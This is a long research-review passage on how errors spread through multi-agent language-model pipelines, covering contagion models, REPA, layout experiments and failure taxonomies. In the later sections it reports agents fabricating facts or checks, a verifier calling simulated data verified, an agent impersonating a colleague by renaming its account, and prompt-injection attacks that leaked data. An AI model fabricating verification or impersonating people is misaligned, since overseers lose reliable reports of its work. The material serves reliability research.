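### The branching model

The branching model, unlike a chain, can represent one error turning into several. Its only inputs are the number of later steps that read each output and the probability that each reader adopts an error in it. If three steps read each wrong output and each adopts the error with probability 0.4, one error produces 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 new ones on average, and each of those produces another 1.2 on average, and so on. Epidemiologists call the same quantity the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one case causes.

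The table shows the expected number of errors in each generation, and what happens if the adoption rate halves.

| Generation | Adoption 0.4 | Adoption 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original error | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.08 |
| **Total** | **9.93** | **2.38** |

Halving adoption cuts the total by about three quarters, because the reduction compounds with every generation. If the reproduction number is above 1, the expected total grows without limit as the pipeline gets longer. Below 1, the expected total has a ceiling, which is 2.5 for a reproduction number of 0.6. *FoE* (2026) uses the same kind of sum for errors that lead to further errors within one language model's written reasoning.

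These are averages, and single runs can differ greatly from them. With three readers and an adoption rate of 0.4, there is a 22% chance that no reader adopts the original error. Even in an endless pipeline, about 56% of such errors would eventually die out. An engineer who injected this fault only once could easily see nothing happen and conclude that the pipeline was safe.

Each agent in the invoice pipeline passes its result to only one other, so the reproduction number for these hand-offs cannot exceed 1. An error that every agent accepts will reach the end without multiplying. An error in the shared supplier record can multiply, however, because every later invoice from that supplier draws on the record.

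The branching model also assumes an endless supply of new readers, whereas a group of six agents soon runs out. Xie and colleagues therefore track each agent's probability of having adopted the claim. In their model, an error grows at first if the adoption rate per link, multiplied by a measure of how densely the agents are connected, exceeds the correction rate, which is the rate at which agents drop the claim. If every agent receives messages from the same number of others, this measure equals that number. When they fitted the model to their experiments, adoption rates ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 and correction rates were at most 0.025 per round, so an error needs very few links to grow.

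### An experiment on contagion

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, July 2026) models correction more fully. An agent that receives a false claim may reject it, or may adopt it and pass it on. An agent that has adopted the claim may later correct itself, and may then lose the correction. When all agents are alike, the reproduction number is the product of the share of exposed agents that adopt the claim, the exposure that a sender causes through each link before correcting itself, and the number of links per agent.

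Links are also useful because they let agents compare independent answers and go with the majority. In the paper's example of 32 agents, each answer is right 65% of the time, and an agent needs 16 links for its majority vote to be right 90% of the time. If one third of exposed agents adopt a false claim, the reproduction number reaches 1 at 25 links, so 16 to 24 links achieve that accuracy while keeping the reproduction number below 1. If two thirds adopt it, no number of links achieves both.

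This trade-off depends on how much the agents communicate. If each sender has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its links, adding a link weakens the others and the reproduction number stays the same.

Niu and colleagues then simulated 21,000 outbreaks. With one third adopting and a fixed exposure per link, the claim reached at least seven of the 32 agents in 4.6% of runs with 16 links per agent and in 19.6% with 30. This probability rose gradually, without a jump when the reproduction number passed 1.

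They also ran an experiment with six copies of the language model Grok 4.3 and 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. Every agent had a private source with the right answer and a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. The researchers made one agent assert the wrong answer, labelled its report 0.80 reliable, and connected each agent to two, four or all five of the others. An average of 0.667 neighbours immediately adopted the wrong answer when the agent had two neighbours, 1.333 when it had four and 1.667 when it had five, which is one third of the exposed neighbours in each case.

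That constant share follows from the design. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability. Two of the six private sources were below 0.80, so a third of the agents would always accept the wrong answer when they received it. In the 12 questions that the researchers followed to the end, the wrong answer reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two links and 33% when each had four. A fifth link added nothing because no susceptible agents remained. The experiment confirms that more links mean more exposures when each link carries the same amount, but it does not show how often agents accept one another's mistakes when nobody has given them reliability scores.

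### REPA: a separate estimate for each agent

The models so far treat all agents as alike or nearly alike, but in practice one agent may repeat whatever it reads while another checks it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *From Local Errors to System Failures* with their model REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). They measure each agent separately and then use the model to calculate what the whole pipeline will do.

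The method starts with pairs of runs, one with an injected error and one without. A separate language model, the observer, compares the two versions of each agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 on factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task. These four scores represent the change at each point in the pipeline.

Yu and colleagues use these measurements to estimate two matrices, or tables of numbers, for each agent. The input-assembly matrix describes how changes in earlier messages alter the agent's input as a whole. If only one of six messages is altered, the input may barely change. The agent-response matrix describes how a change in the input alters the output. Its entries are small for an agent that corrects or ignores errors. It can also show one kind of error turning into another, as when a false fact leads an agent to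 write something irrelevant.

Multiplying the two matrices gives the effect of one agent on the next. To use single numbers instead of matrices, suppose 80% of a change in one agent's output reaches the next agent's input, and the next agent passes on half of that. The effect of this link is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. After two such links, 0.16 of the change remains. If several routes lead to the same agent, their effects add up.

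REPA places the effects of all the links in one large matrix, W. Multiplying W by itself gives the effects that arrive after two hand-offs, W³ those that arrive after three, and so on. The total is the sum

S = I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ

where I, the identity matrix, stands for the original change and L is the number of hand-offs on the longest route. If agents send work back and forth, REPA counts each turn as a separate step, so every route ends and the sum is finite.

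This sum reduces to the branching model when a single number describes the spread. Suppose each output goes to three later agents and every link has an effect of 0.4. After k hand-offs, 3ᵏ agents are affected and each changes by 0.4ᵏ, for a total of 1.2ᵏ. Over five generations, the sum is 1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2⁵, or about 9.9, as in the table above. However, 0.4 is the probability that an agent adopts the whole error in the branching model, while in REPA it is the fraction of a change that carries over. REPA also isolates the change in the final answer, whereas the branching total counts errors everywhere.

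### How well REPA predicts

Yu and colleagues estimated the matrices on one set of questions and tested them on another. For the test questions, REPA received only the change at the point of injection and the route messages would take. The researchers then checked whether REPA correctly ranked the test conditions by how much they changed the final answer. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation.

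| Method | Rank correlation, Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 122B | Average error in predicted size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One number for the whole pipeline | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.27–0.29 |
| One number for each kind of error | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26–0.28 |
| Direct regression, with one matrix from injected change to final answer | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25–0.26 |
| REPA | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.22–0.24 |

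REPA's average correlation is 0.84, against 0.47 for direct regression, so knowing the route and the individual agents helps a great deal with ranking. It helps much less with predicting the size of the change, where the errors are only slightly smaller. REPA is therefore better for finding a pipeline's weak points than for estimating how much damage a fault will do, and its scores are not probabilities of failure. The measurements behind the table are also flawed, because the observer received information about the injected error and was instructed not to treat it as evidence.

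The researchers separately measured the loss of correct answers in six arrangements of agents, using questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. When they gave false information to only one agent, average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the language model. It fell by 16 to 27 points when they gave the false information to every agent that read the shared input. This resembles Perrow's common-mode failure, because the agents no longer had a source without the false information to check against.

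The loss of accuracy also depended on how the agents were arranged. With the 14B model and shared false information, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when the agents formed a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when they worked in a feedback loop. The 122B model was the most accurate without injected errors, but it still lost between 21 and 33 percentage points in the six arrangements.

REPA can also trace a bad result back to the agent that caused it. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent and tried to identify it from the changes in the pipeline. Comparing each agent's work with a normal run identified the disabled agent in 43% of cases. REPA, which subtracts the deterioration an agent inherits from earlier ones, identified it in 77%.

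Another test used REPA to choose one agent to receive documents from a search. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no search, for 16% more tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of a run. Giving the documents to the agents at the start of the pipeline cost more and helped less. The gain shows that REPA can find a good place to add evidence, but these runs contained no injected errors, so they don't show whether the evidence would stop a fault from spreading.

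To test whether the predictions hold across subjects, the researchers built ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions. It covers seven subjects, from the Roman Empire to blockchain, and includes questions from three existing collections. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Good rankings again did not guarantee good estimates of size. The ranking was good for questions about both DNA and photosynthesis, but the average error was 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis. All the tests used models from the Qwen family, and the agents only answered questions and changed nothing outside the pipeline. The effects of actions such as making a payment or overwriting a record would have to be measured separately.

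### Faults that nobody injects

Fault injection can reveal interactions that nobody suspected, but only if the engineer chooses a fault that triggers them. An engineer who altered the account number in the invoice pipeline would discover that the third agent's update defeats the fourth agent's check. Altering the amount would not reveal this, because the second agent would compare it with the order and stop the invoice.

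Perrow's theory is about combinations of faults, like the one at Three Mile Island, which are even harder to find. Suppose an engineer lists 20 possible faults at each of the invoice pipeline's four hand-offs. Testing the 80 faults one at a time is manageable, but there are also 3,160 pairs and about 1.6 million combinations of four. Repeating runs to allow for chance would add even more tests.

The models cannot predict what Perrow calls "negative synergy", in which faults together do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. The branching and contagion models follow one false claim at a time. REPA can take in two faults at once, but its equations are linear, so the predicted effect of both together is exactly the sum of their separate effects.

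REPA also sets the effect between two agents to zero unless the workflow connects them. On the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, oil reached the engine room along a shaft that nobody had thought of as a connection. In a pipeline, the equivalent might be a budget or database that two agents share but that does not appear in the record of messages. If engineers leave it out of the workflow, the predicted spread along that route is zero, however carefully they have measured each agent.

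## Does the arrangement of agents change how far a fault spreads?

REPA traces a fault through a pipeline's existing layout, but designers can also change that layout. In a chain, each agent receives work only from the one before it. In a flat arrangement, all the agents exchange messages with one another. In a hierarchy, one agent assigns the others' work, judges it, or both.

Researchers have compared these arrangements by putting faults into each, and hierarchies ranked first in one experiment and last in another. The most likely explanation is that the arrangement matters less than whether the agent making the decision has a second source of evidence.

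### One faulty agent in six systems

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent at a time into six existing systems, two for each arrangement. To make an agent faulty, they either rewrote its instructions so that it would make mistakes that were hard to spot, or intercepted its messages and, in the standard setting, put errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences. The systems wrote programs, solved arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translated sentences, and judged which of two chatbot answers was better.

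Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchies, 10.5% in the flat systems and 23.7% in the chains. The order was the same for both methods and for both language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Those models are several generations old. The 2026 experiments described below changed both the models and the kind of fault, so they do not repeat this test.

Some features of the design favoured the hierarchies. Their faulty agent was a debater or a problem-solver, never the judge or critic who gave the final answer, whereas in the chains it was the programmer, whose code all the later work depended on. One of the two chains and one of the two flat systems did only programming, where losses from faults averaged 22.6%, compared with 9.9% in arithmetic and about 5% in the other two tasks. The paper's conclusion also puts the hierarchies' losses higher, at 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, so the size of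 their advantage is uncertain.

Planted errors sometimes improved the results, and the hierarchies' average also includes these cases. In a flat system, for example, an agent noticed a planted bug and asked for a correction, and the rewrite also removed a bug that was already there. Such gains appeared in both hierarchies and in one flat system, but in neither chain.

Huang and colleagues tested faults in agents that give instructions, but only in a chain and a flat system. The chain solved 26.8% of the programming problems when the programmer was faulty and 22.0% when the fault was in the product manager, which tells the programmer what to build. The flat system showed a similar gap. Each gap is only seven or eight problems out of 164, but both systems solved fewer problems when the faulty agent was the one giving instructions.

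### Why the rankings disagree

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with faulty messages, flat pipelines completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies. Nearly all of the difference came from faults in the final message, which hands the evidence to the agent that checks the work or makes the decision. The flat layout's success rate was over 66 percentage points higher when that message never arrived and 41 to 42 points higher when it arrived corrupted. When the fault was in an earlier message, the layouts differed by less than one point.

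The flat layout did better because the deciding agent had another way to get the same evidence. Switching to the flat layout fixed 19% to 27% of the runs that had failed under another layout, whereas switching to another language model fixed at most 4.5%.

Huang and colleagues explain their hierarchies' success in much the same way. Several agents had worked on the same problem, so the agent at the top could compare their answers. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy, the deciding agent had no other answers to compare when the evidence failed to arrive. The successful layouts all had a second source for the decision, but their shape differed between experiments.

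*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) also found that a fault's spread depends on how the agents are connected. The agents predicted from a person's record whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, would reoffend, or would return to hospital. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with biased ones and counted how many later decisions changed. Decisions changed most in chains and rings, and least in meshes and fully connected groups. Every agent had the person's record, so an agent in a well-connected group could compare one biased answer with several honest ones and with its own reading of the record.

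Extra links help much less when all the agents rely on the same bad source. Yu and colleagues' mesh did very badly when every agent had read the same false information. *Corrupting Ties* counts any changed decision, whether better or worse, and some models moved away from the injected bias instead of adopting it.

Rearranging the invoice pipeline would therefore achieve little by itself. If the company put an orchestrator agent above the other five, the orchestrator would receive several reports with the same wrong account number, because they all relied on the same misreading. It would need the old supplier record or a second reading of the scan to detect the error.

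Layout may also affect what kind of failure occurs. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) compares labelled records of failed runs and finds a strong statistical association between layout and type of failure. In layered pipelines, agents more often withheld information or ignored what they received, so facts from early stages never reached later ones. Agents that shared a pool of messages more often drifted from the task's specification or acted against their own reasoning. However, different software frameworks use different layouts, so the frameworks may explain part of the association.

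### Teams of agents compared with one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how well a single agent and four kinds of team did on ordinary tasks, without planting any faults. The standard team had three working agents. The current version covers 260 configurations, each combining one of nine language models, an arrangement of agents and one of six sets of tasks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

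Independent agents worked in isolation, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. Decentralised agents debated for three rounds. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator, but the workers could also message each other directly. The researchers matched the total reasoning budget across arrangements, so each agent in a team had a smaller budget than the single agent.

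| Arrangement | Success rate | Error rate relative to one agent | Trace-level factor | Turns per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The third column is calculated from the success rates. For example, a single agent fails 53.4% of the time and independent agents fail 63.0% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.18.

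Results differed widely between the tasks behind these averages. In financial analysis, agents could study the news, company filings and operations separately, and centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time, against 34.9% for one agent. In planning tasks from the game Minecraft, each step depended on the one before, and centralised teams succeeded 28.2% of the time, against 56.8% for one agent. To craft a stone wall, one agent looked up the recipe, placed the stones and made the wall. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, two of which had nothing useful to do.

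The paper's best-supported finding is that teams add little once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict success. On configurations held back for testing, it explained about 37% of the variation in success and identified the best arrangement in 87% of cases. But when they applied it to three newer models, it predicted each time that the hybrid arrangement would do best. In all three cases, a centralised or decentralised team did better.

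### What 17.2 does and does not mean

The trace-level factors in the table are easy to misread as ratios of error rates, which would mean that independent agents make 17.2 times as many mistakes as one agent and that an orchestrator reduces this to 4.4 times. Banu (2026) reads them this way in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*. The wording in Kim and colleagues' paper encourages this reading, since it describes individual mistakes cascading to the final output.

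Kim and colleagues define two different factors. The task-level factor is the ratio of error rates, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3, though their average success rates give slightly lower ratios, from 0.98 to 1.18. The trace-level factor, which is the source of the figures 17.2 and 4.4, estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produced in recorded runs.

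A short calculation confirms that 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure probabilities. Suppose that each of n agents fails with probability p, and that the team fails whenever at least one of them does. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, so

P(team fails) ≤ p + p + … + p = np

Dividing by p shows that the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. Banu derives this bound for independent errors, but it also holds for correlated ones. Three agents with independent errors approach the limit of 3 only when failures are rare. If each agent fails 10% of the time, the team fails 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time, or 2.71 times as often as one agent.

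This argument relies on the assumption that an agent fails no more often in a team than alone, which might not be true when the agent has a smaller budget. Another limit applies even without that assumption. The single agent failed on 53.4% of the tasks, and no team can fail on more than 100%, so no team, whatever its size or arrangement, could have failed more than 1/0.534 = 1.87 times as often.

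A checker that catches a share d of the errors and adds none of its own lowers the bound from n to n(1 − d). In Banu's example, a reviewer who catches half the errors of three agents cuts the team's failure rate from 27.1% to about 14.3%.

The figure of 17.2 is hard to explain even as a measure of extra work. Independent agents never communicate, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them in their classification of errors. The figure is also not a ratio of total work, because these agents took only 1.6 times as many turns as a single agent.

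The trace-level factor did not predict performance by itself once the statistical model took the other measurements into account (p = 0.658). If the factor had no effect, chance would produce an association at least this strong about two times in three. This is only weak evidence that the factor doesn't matter, because it has just five values, one for each arrangement, and the analysis cannot easily separate its effect from other differences between the arrangements. Arrangements with high factors showed some sign of doing worse on tasks that a single agent already handled well (p = 0.022), but this result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many relationships at once.

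### How well the layout predicts the spread

It might be possible to predict how far a fault spreads from the diagram of a pipeline, by counting how many agents lie downstream of the fault and how many others each agent takes input from. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) tested a formula of this kind, but tracked changes in the values that agents expressed, not mistakes in tasks. The agents answered questions about 56 human values, such as equality and national security. The researchers pushed one agent towards or away from a value by showing it slanted answers, then measured how far the final agents moved as a fraction of the push.

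The formula multiplies two quantities and divides by a third:

predicted spread = β × R ÷ (1 + number of incoming links)

Here β is how strongly an agent responds to what others say, and R is the share of final agents that the disturbed agent can reach. The number of incoming links is the number of agents the disturbed agent listens to, whose undisturbed answers weaken the disturbance. If β is 0.6, the disturbed agent can reach every final agent and it listens to two others, the predicted value is 0.6 × 1 ÷ 3 = 0.2.

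Across 144 combinations of value, layout and starting point, the formula explained only 12% of the variation in spread, even though it includes both the agents' responsiveness and the layout. Its predictions matched the spread fairly well in a mesh (correlation 0.67) and a chain (0.52). In a star, where every agent communicates through a central one, the correlation was −0.23, so the formula tended to predict more spread where there was less.

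Layout may account for more than 12% of how faults spread. The layouts had different numbers of agents, which makes their scores hard to compare, and a better formula might have predicted the spread more accurately from the same diagram. REPA ranked its test conditions much more accurately after measuring each agent's response along each route, though on different tasks. Within a given layout, Liu and colleagues found that a disturbance spread further if it began at a central agent or could reach more of the final agents.

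A low average can also hide a large effect on one agent. In a further set of 60 combinations, the most affected final agent typically moved more than twice as far as the average one. In the invoice pipeline, the average could be low even if the agent making payments had moved a long way.

Liu and colleagues also tested a chain of three agents that planned, drafted and revised opinion pieces. They instructed only the planner to favour a particular value. On a scale from 1 to 7, the finished pieces scored between 6.89 and 7.00 for that value, compared with 3.00 or 4.00 without the instruction. Almost all of the slant remained after drafting and revision. The other two agents' tasks were to write up the plan and polish the result, and neither involved removing the slant.

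### Why cutting links is not enough

Independent agents had the lowest average success rate in Kim and colleagues' experiments, although a reader of Perrow might expect them to be the safest team. They cannot affect one another, so their interactions are as simple as a team's can be, and a delay in one need not hold up the others until the final step.

The smaller budget per agent may explain part of this, but the other teams had the same handicap and did about as well as a single agent. Unlike those teams, the independent agents had nobody to compare their outputs. Because they were not linked, they could neither mislead nor correct one another. Perrow had noticed a similar drawback in loosely coupled industries, where a warning from one plant could take many months to reach the next.

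The result does not contradict Perrow's theory, which claims that fewer interactions mean fewer system accidents, not fewer failures of every kind. When an isolated agent makes a mistake and the final step copies it into the answer, the consequences follow an expected path, so this is a component failure. For a designer who wants to prevent both kinds of failure, removing a link improves safety only if the link carried more errors than corrections, or if another check replaces it.

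Results with newer models are somewhat more mixed. On web-research tasks, independent agents succeeded more often than a single agent with Gemini 3.0 Pro (40% against 36%) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (36% against 34%), but less often with GPT-5.2 (35% against 45%). Centralised teams did better than independent agents with all three models, succeeding 44% to 48% of the time.

### Perrow's dilemma and the orchestrator

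If agents need someone to compare their work, an orchestrator is the obvious candidate. This raises Perrow's question of who should have the authority to act. At a dam, central control works well because experts can decide in advance how to handle each kind of trouble, and staff can follow the drill without discussion. At a university, people close to a problem have time to investigate it and try out solutions. A nuclear plant needs its operators to follow the drill at once, but also to abandon it when it doesn't fit what is happening. At Three Mile Island, the rule about the pressurizer did not fit. Perrow thought an organisation could not demand both from the same people at the same time.

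Some evidence favours central control of agents. In Kim and colleagues' recorded runs, the rate of omitting information the team had already established was 24.1% with independent agents and 8.3% with an orchestrator. The rate of logical contradictions was 16.8% with independent agents and 9.1% with an orchestrator. An agent that sees everyone's work can notice gaps and conflicts that the others cannot.

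However, an error in the orchestrator can reach every agent. Xie and colleagues planted errors in star-shaped systems and found that errors at the centre spread further than errors in a worker. In LangGraph, a widely used framework, an error at the centre made the whole system fail every time. Chataigner and colleagues also found larger effects when they injected bias into the centre of a star. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives software engineers the same warning.

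Xie and colleagues explain the difference with a score for how central each agent is. An agent's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, and early in an outbreak, an error grows in proportion to the score of the agent where it began. In a star with four workers, the orchestrator scores 2 and each worker scores 1. These scores fit the definition because the orchestrator's neighbours add up to 4 and each worker's only neighbour scores 2, so both totals are twice the agent's own score. An error that starts with the orchestrator therefore has twice the initial effect of one that starts with a worker. A worker's error can also reach the other workers only if the orchestrator adopts it.

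The orchestrator thus protects the pipeline from workers' mistakes but exposes it to the orchestrator's own. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the orchestrator is wrong and how many worker errors it catches. Huang and colleagues' main comparison could not settle this for hierarchies because the top agent was never the faulty one.

Other evidence supports Perrow's point about local knowledge. Kim and colleagues built centralised teams from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family and tried each model in both roles. The teams did better when the workers had the stronger model, in all three families:

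| Model family | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 19% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 42% |
| Google | 18% | 23% |

The differences are small and come from a single set of 100 web-research tasks, but they suggest that good judgement matters most in the agents that read the evidence, because an orchestrator sees only what the workers report. In the invoice pipeline, even an excellent orchestrator would have no reason to doubt a 1 if the agent that read it didn't mention that the digit was smudged.

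The hybrid teams came closest to combining central control with local discretion, since their workers could consult one another directly as well as report to an orchestrator. They needed about six times as many turns as a single agent and succeeded slightly less often. Their rate of coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams and 3.2% in decentralised ones. Perrow would have expected something like this, since the extra links gave the agents more ways to interact badly as well as more ways to correct one another.

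Whether central or local control works better seems to depend on the task. Centralised teams did slightly better in financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts. Decentralised teams did better in web research, where one discovery can change what everyone else should look for. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends a fixed sequence for known analyses that feed into one summary, and a shared workspace for an open-ended investigation. Both the results and the advice are consistent with Perrow's view that complex work needs local discretion.

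The Minecraft tasks fit less well, because their strict order of steps should have favoured central control, but the centralised teams did worse than the decentralised ones, and a single agent beat them all. A single agent avoids the dilemma to some extent because the agent that decides has also seen the evidence. Reactor operators do not have this option because no one person can watch the whole plant. A company with a short task might have it if one agent can hold all the relevant information and something outside the agent checks its work.

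None of these experiments tests the half of the dilemma that concerns speed. Perrow's argument for central control assumes a process that cannot be paused, but Kim and colleagues' agents could take another turn without the situation getting worse. A fair test would give centralised and decentralised teams the same unfamiliar fault in a simulated live system, such as a telephone network, and let the damage grow while they worked out what to do.

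## Are the recorded failures of agent pipelines system accidents?

Fault injection shows how pipelines can fail. Researchers have also studied how they fail without injected faults, by reading the records of failed runs and investigating incidents in working systems. Most of the failures recorded in enough detail to classify look like component failures. The few clear system accidents involving agents come from one personal assistant that ran for months, and they did little damage.

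Perrow classes an accident as a system accident if several faults interacted in a way the designers had not anticipated. A surprising mistake by a language model does not meet this test if its consequences were predictable. Applying the test requires knowing what the designers anticipated, and records of agent failures seldom include that.

### Ninety-five failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the November 2026 paper with the three-state model of recovery, also analyses 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The agents were answering questions or writing programs in isolated test environments. In 92 of the runs they did nothing to a shared or outside system, and the sample has no equivalent of the invoice pipeline's payment to the wrong account.

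A language model, Anthropic's Claude, annotated the runs. A separate instance read each run from beginning to end, identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, and filled in a form with 38 fields. A program then checked that every form used the permitted values. For 88 runs, the researchers could compare Claude's answer with the step that human annotators had earlier marked as decisive. The two were at most one step apart in 52 of these runs. Claude often chose an earlier step, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption behind the decisive step. It chose a later step in 11 runs, which the researchers checked by hand. No human readers repeated the full annotation, so it is unclear how often they would have agreed with Claude.

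The median fault entered 18% of the way through a run, or at step 9 of a 50-step run. The wrong output typically appeared after another two thirds of the run. In 40 runs, the fault was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 25, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never performed. Most often, the false belief then passed to another agent, which acted on it.

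In 68 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence of the error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of these runs and did not act on it in 60 (88%). In 41 of those 60, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

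Noticing a problem rarely helped. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%), and agents responded in 34, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the error. When agents changed the plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so they returned to the same loop.

At Three Mile Island, no instrument measured the water over the core, whereas these agents often had the contradicting evidence in plain words. Their failures therefore look less like Perrow's invisible interactions and more like ordinary lapses. But Claude was looking for contradictions in runs already known to have failed, and evidence is easier to recognise in hindsight. The 88% figure also comes only from failures. If an agent notices a contradiction and corrects the error, the run may succeed and so be left out of the sample. Agents may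 therefore use such evidence far more often than these runs suggest.

Only 34 runs had a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure. An agent caused this second fault in 26 of them, and in the other 8 it was in the software around the agents. These runs are the obvious candidates for system accidents, but two faults can contribute to one failure without interacting, as when two agents each make a mistake that would have spoiled the answer by itself. The form also has no field for what the designers had anticipated, so the 34 runs can't be classified. The other 61 are probably component failures, although Perrow allowed that a single fault can set off a system accident.

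The software faults include one interaction that people had overlooked. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of those runs, the experiment's script then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The people who compiled the collection blamed 21 of the 25 failures on an agent other than the orchestrator. These counts come from a text search of the whole collection, so they do not depend on Claude's judgement.

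The researchers also asked whether returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough. Claude judged that it would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. In the remaining 4, the error had reached state that several agents shared. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgements.

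The paper's opening example comes from a different collection. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent was using the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the directory. It then sent a different colleague its question, addressed to Alex, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was still waiting for a reply. It never copied the code or restored the account's name.

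Few designers would have anticipated the renaming, but it may not have affected the outcome. If it didn't, the run was a component failure, caused by a misdirected message and a wait with no time limit. If the renaming somehow led the agent to write to the wrong person, the case looks more like a system accident. The published account doesn't show which happened.

### Counting failures by type

The best-known classification of multi-agent failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which groups 14 types of failure into three categories. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied it to 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks.

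| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Agents disobey the task description, repeat steps or don't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Agents withhold information, ignore one another or fail to ask for clarification |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Agents stop too early, or check the result incompletely or wrongly |

A language model assigned the labels, and its agreement with human annotators was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The agents used models from the era of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so newer ones may fail in different proportions. The systems also had a shared orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that three of the 14 failure types, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps a separate record.

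The 32.3% is not the share of system accidents. If one agent guesses a missing date wrongly instead of asking another agent for it, the failure involves two agents, but it isn't a system accident because its consequences are easy to foresee. A system accident could also be recorded as a verification failure, because MAST classifies failures by symptom, while Perrow's test concerns their cause. In the 95-run study, Claude labelled 44 runs "incorrect verification". Of these, 16 had begun with a bad decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a garbled hand-off, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective task description.

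Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, come closer to counting interactions. They sorted 62 documented agent failures into four layers: the individual agent, groups of agents, human supervision, and operations. They assigned only 7 failures (11%) mainly to the layer for groups of agents, though 27% involved it in some way. As the main layer, they chose the first one that could have stopped the failure if it had worked properly, a rule that favours the individual agent.

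They also found that 51 of the 62 failures (82%) involved more than one layer. This isn't strong evidence for interaction, because the figure includes any case in which an agent made a mistake and its supervisors failed to catch it. A missed check is a second fault, but not necessarily an unanticipated interaction. Many of the 62 cases were also deliberate attacks, such as hidden instructions that made an agent leak data, whereas Perrow's theory is about accidents.

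### Silent failures in a personal assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives much fuller accounts of how individual failures happened. Wu designed and operates a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026. It carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as finding themes in the owner's notes, and sends the results through messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu investigated 22 incidents in which something went wrong while every automatic indicator looked normal.

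| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Quirks of the computer or platform | 1 | An old version of a standard program disables a watchdog's alarm |
| Mistaken design assumptions | 4 | The model leaves out one line of its answer, and every later field shifts by one |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A used-up quota reaches the owner as a bare "502" error |
| Fabrication from polluted input | 4 | The model turns error messages into a news analysis |
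| Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never runs because nobody has added it to the schedule |

The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. At least 28 times, a sign of the error existed but did not reach a person in a usable form. The assistant had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, yet about 70% of the silent failures were found when a person noticed something odd in the output.

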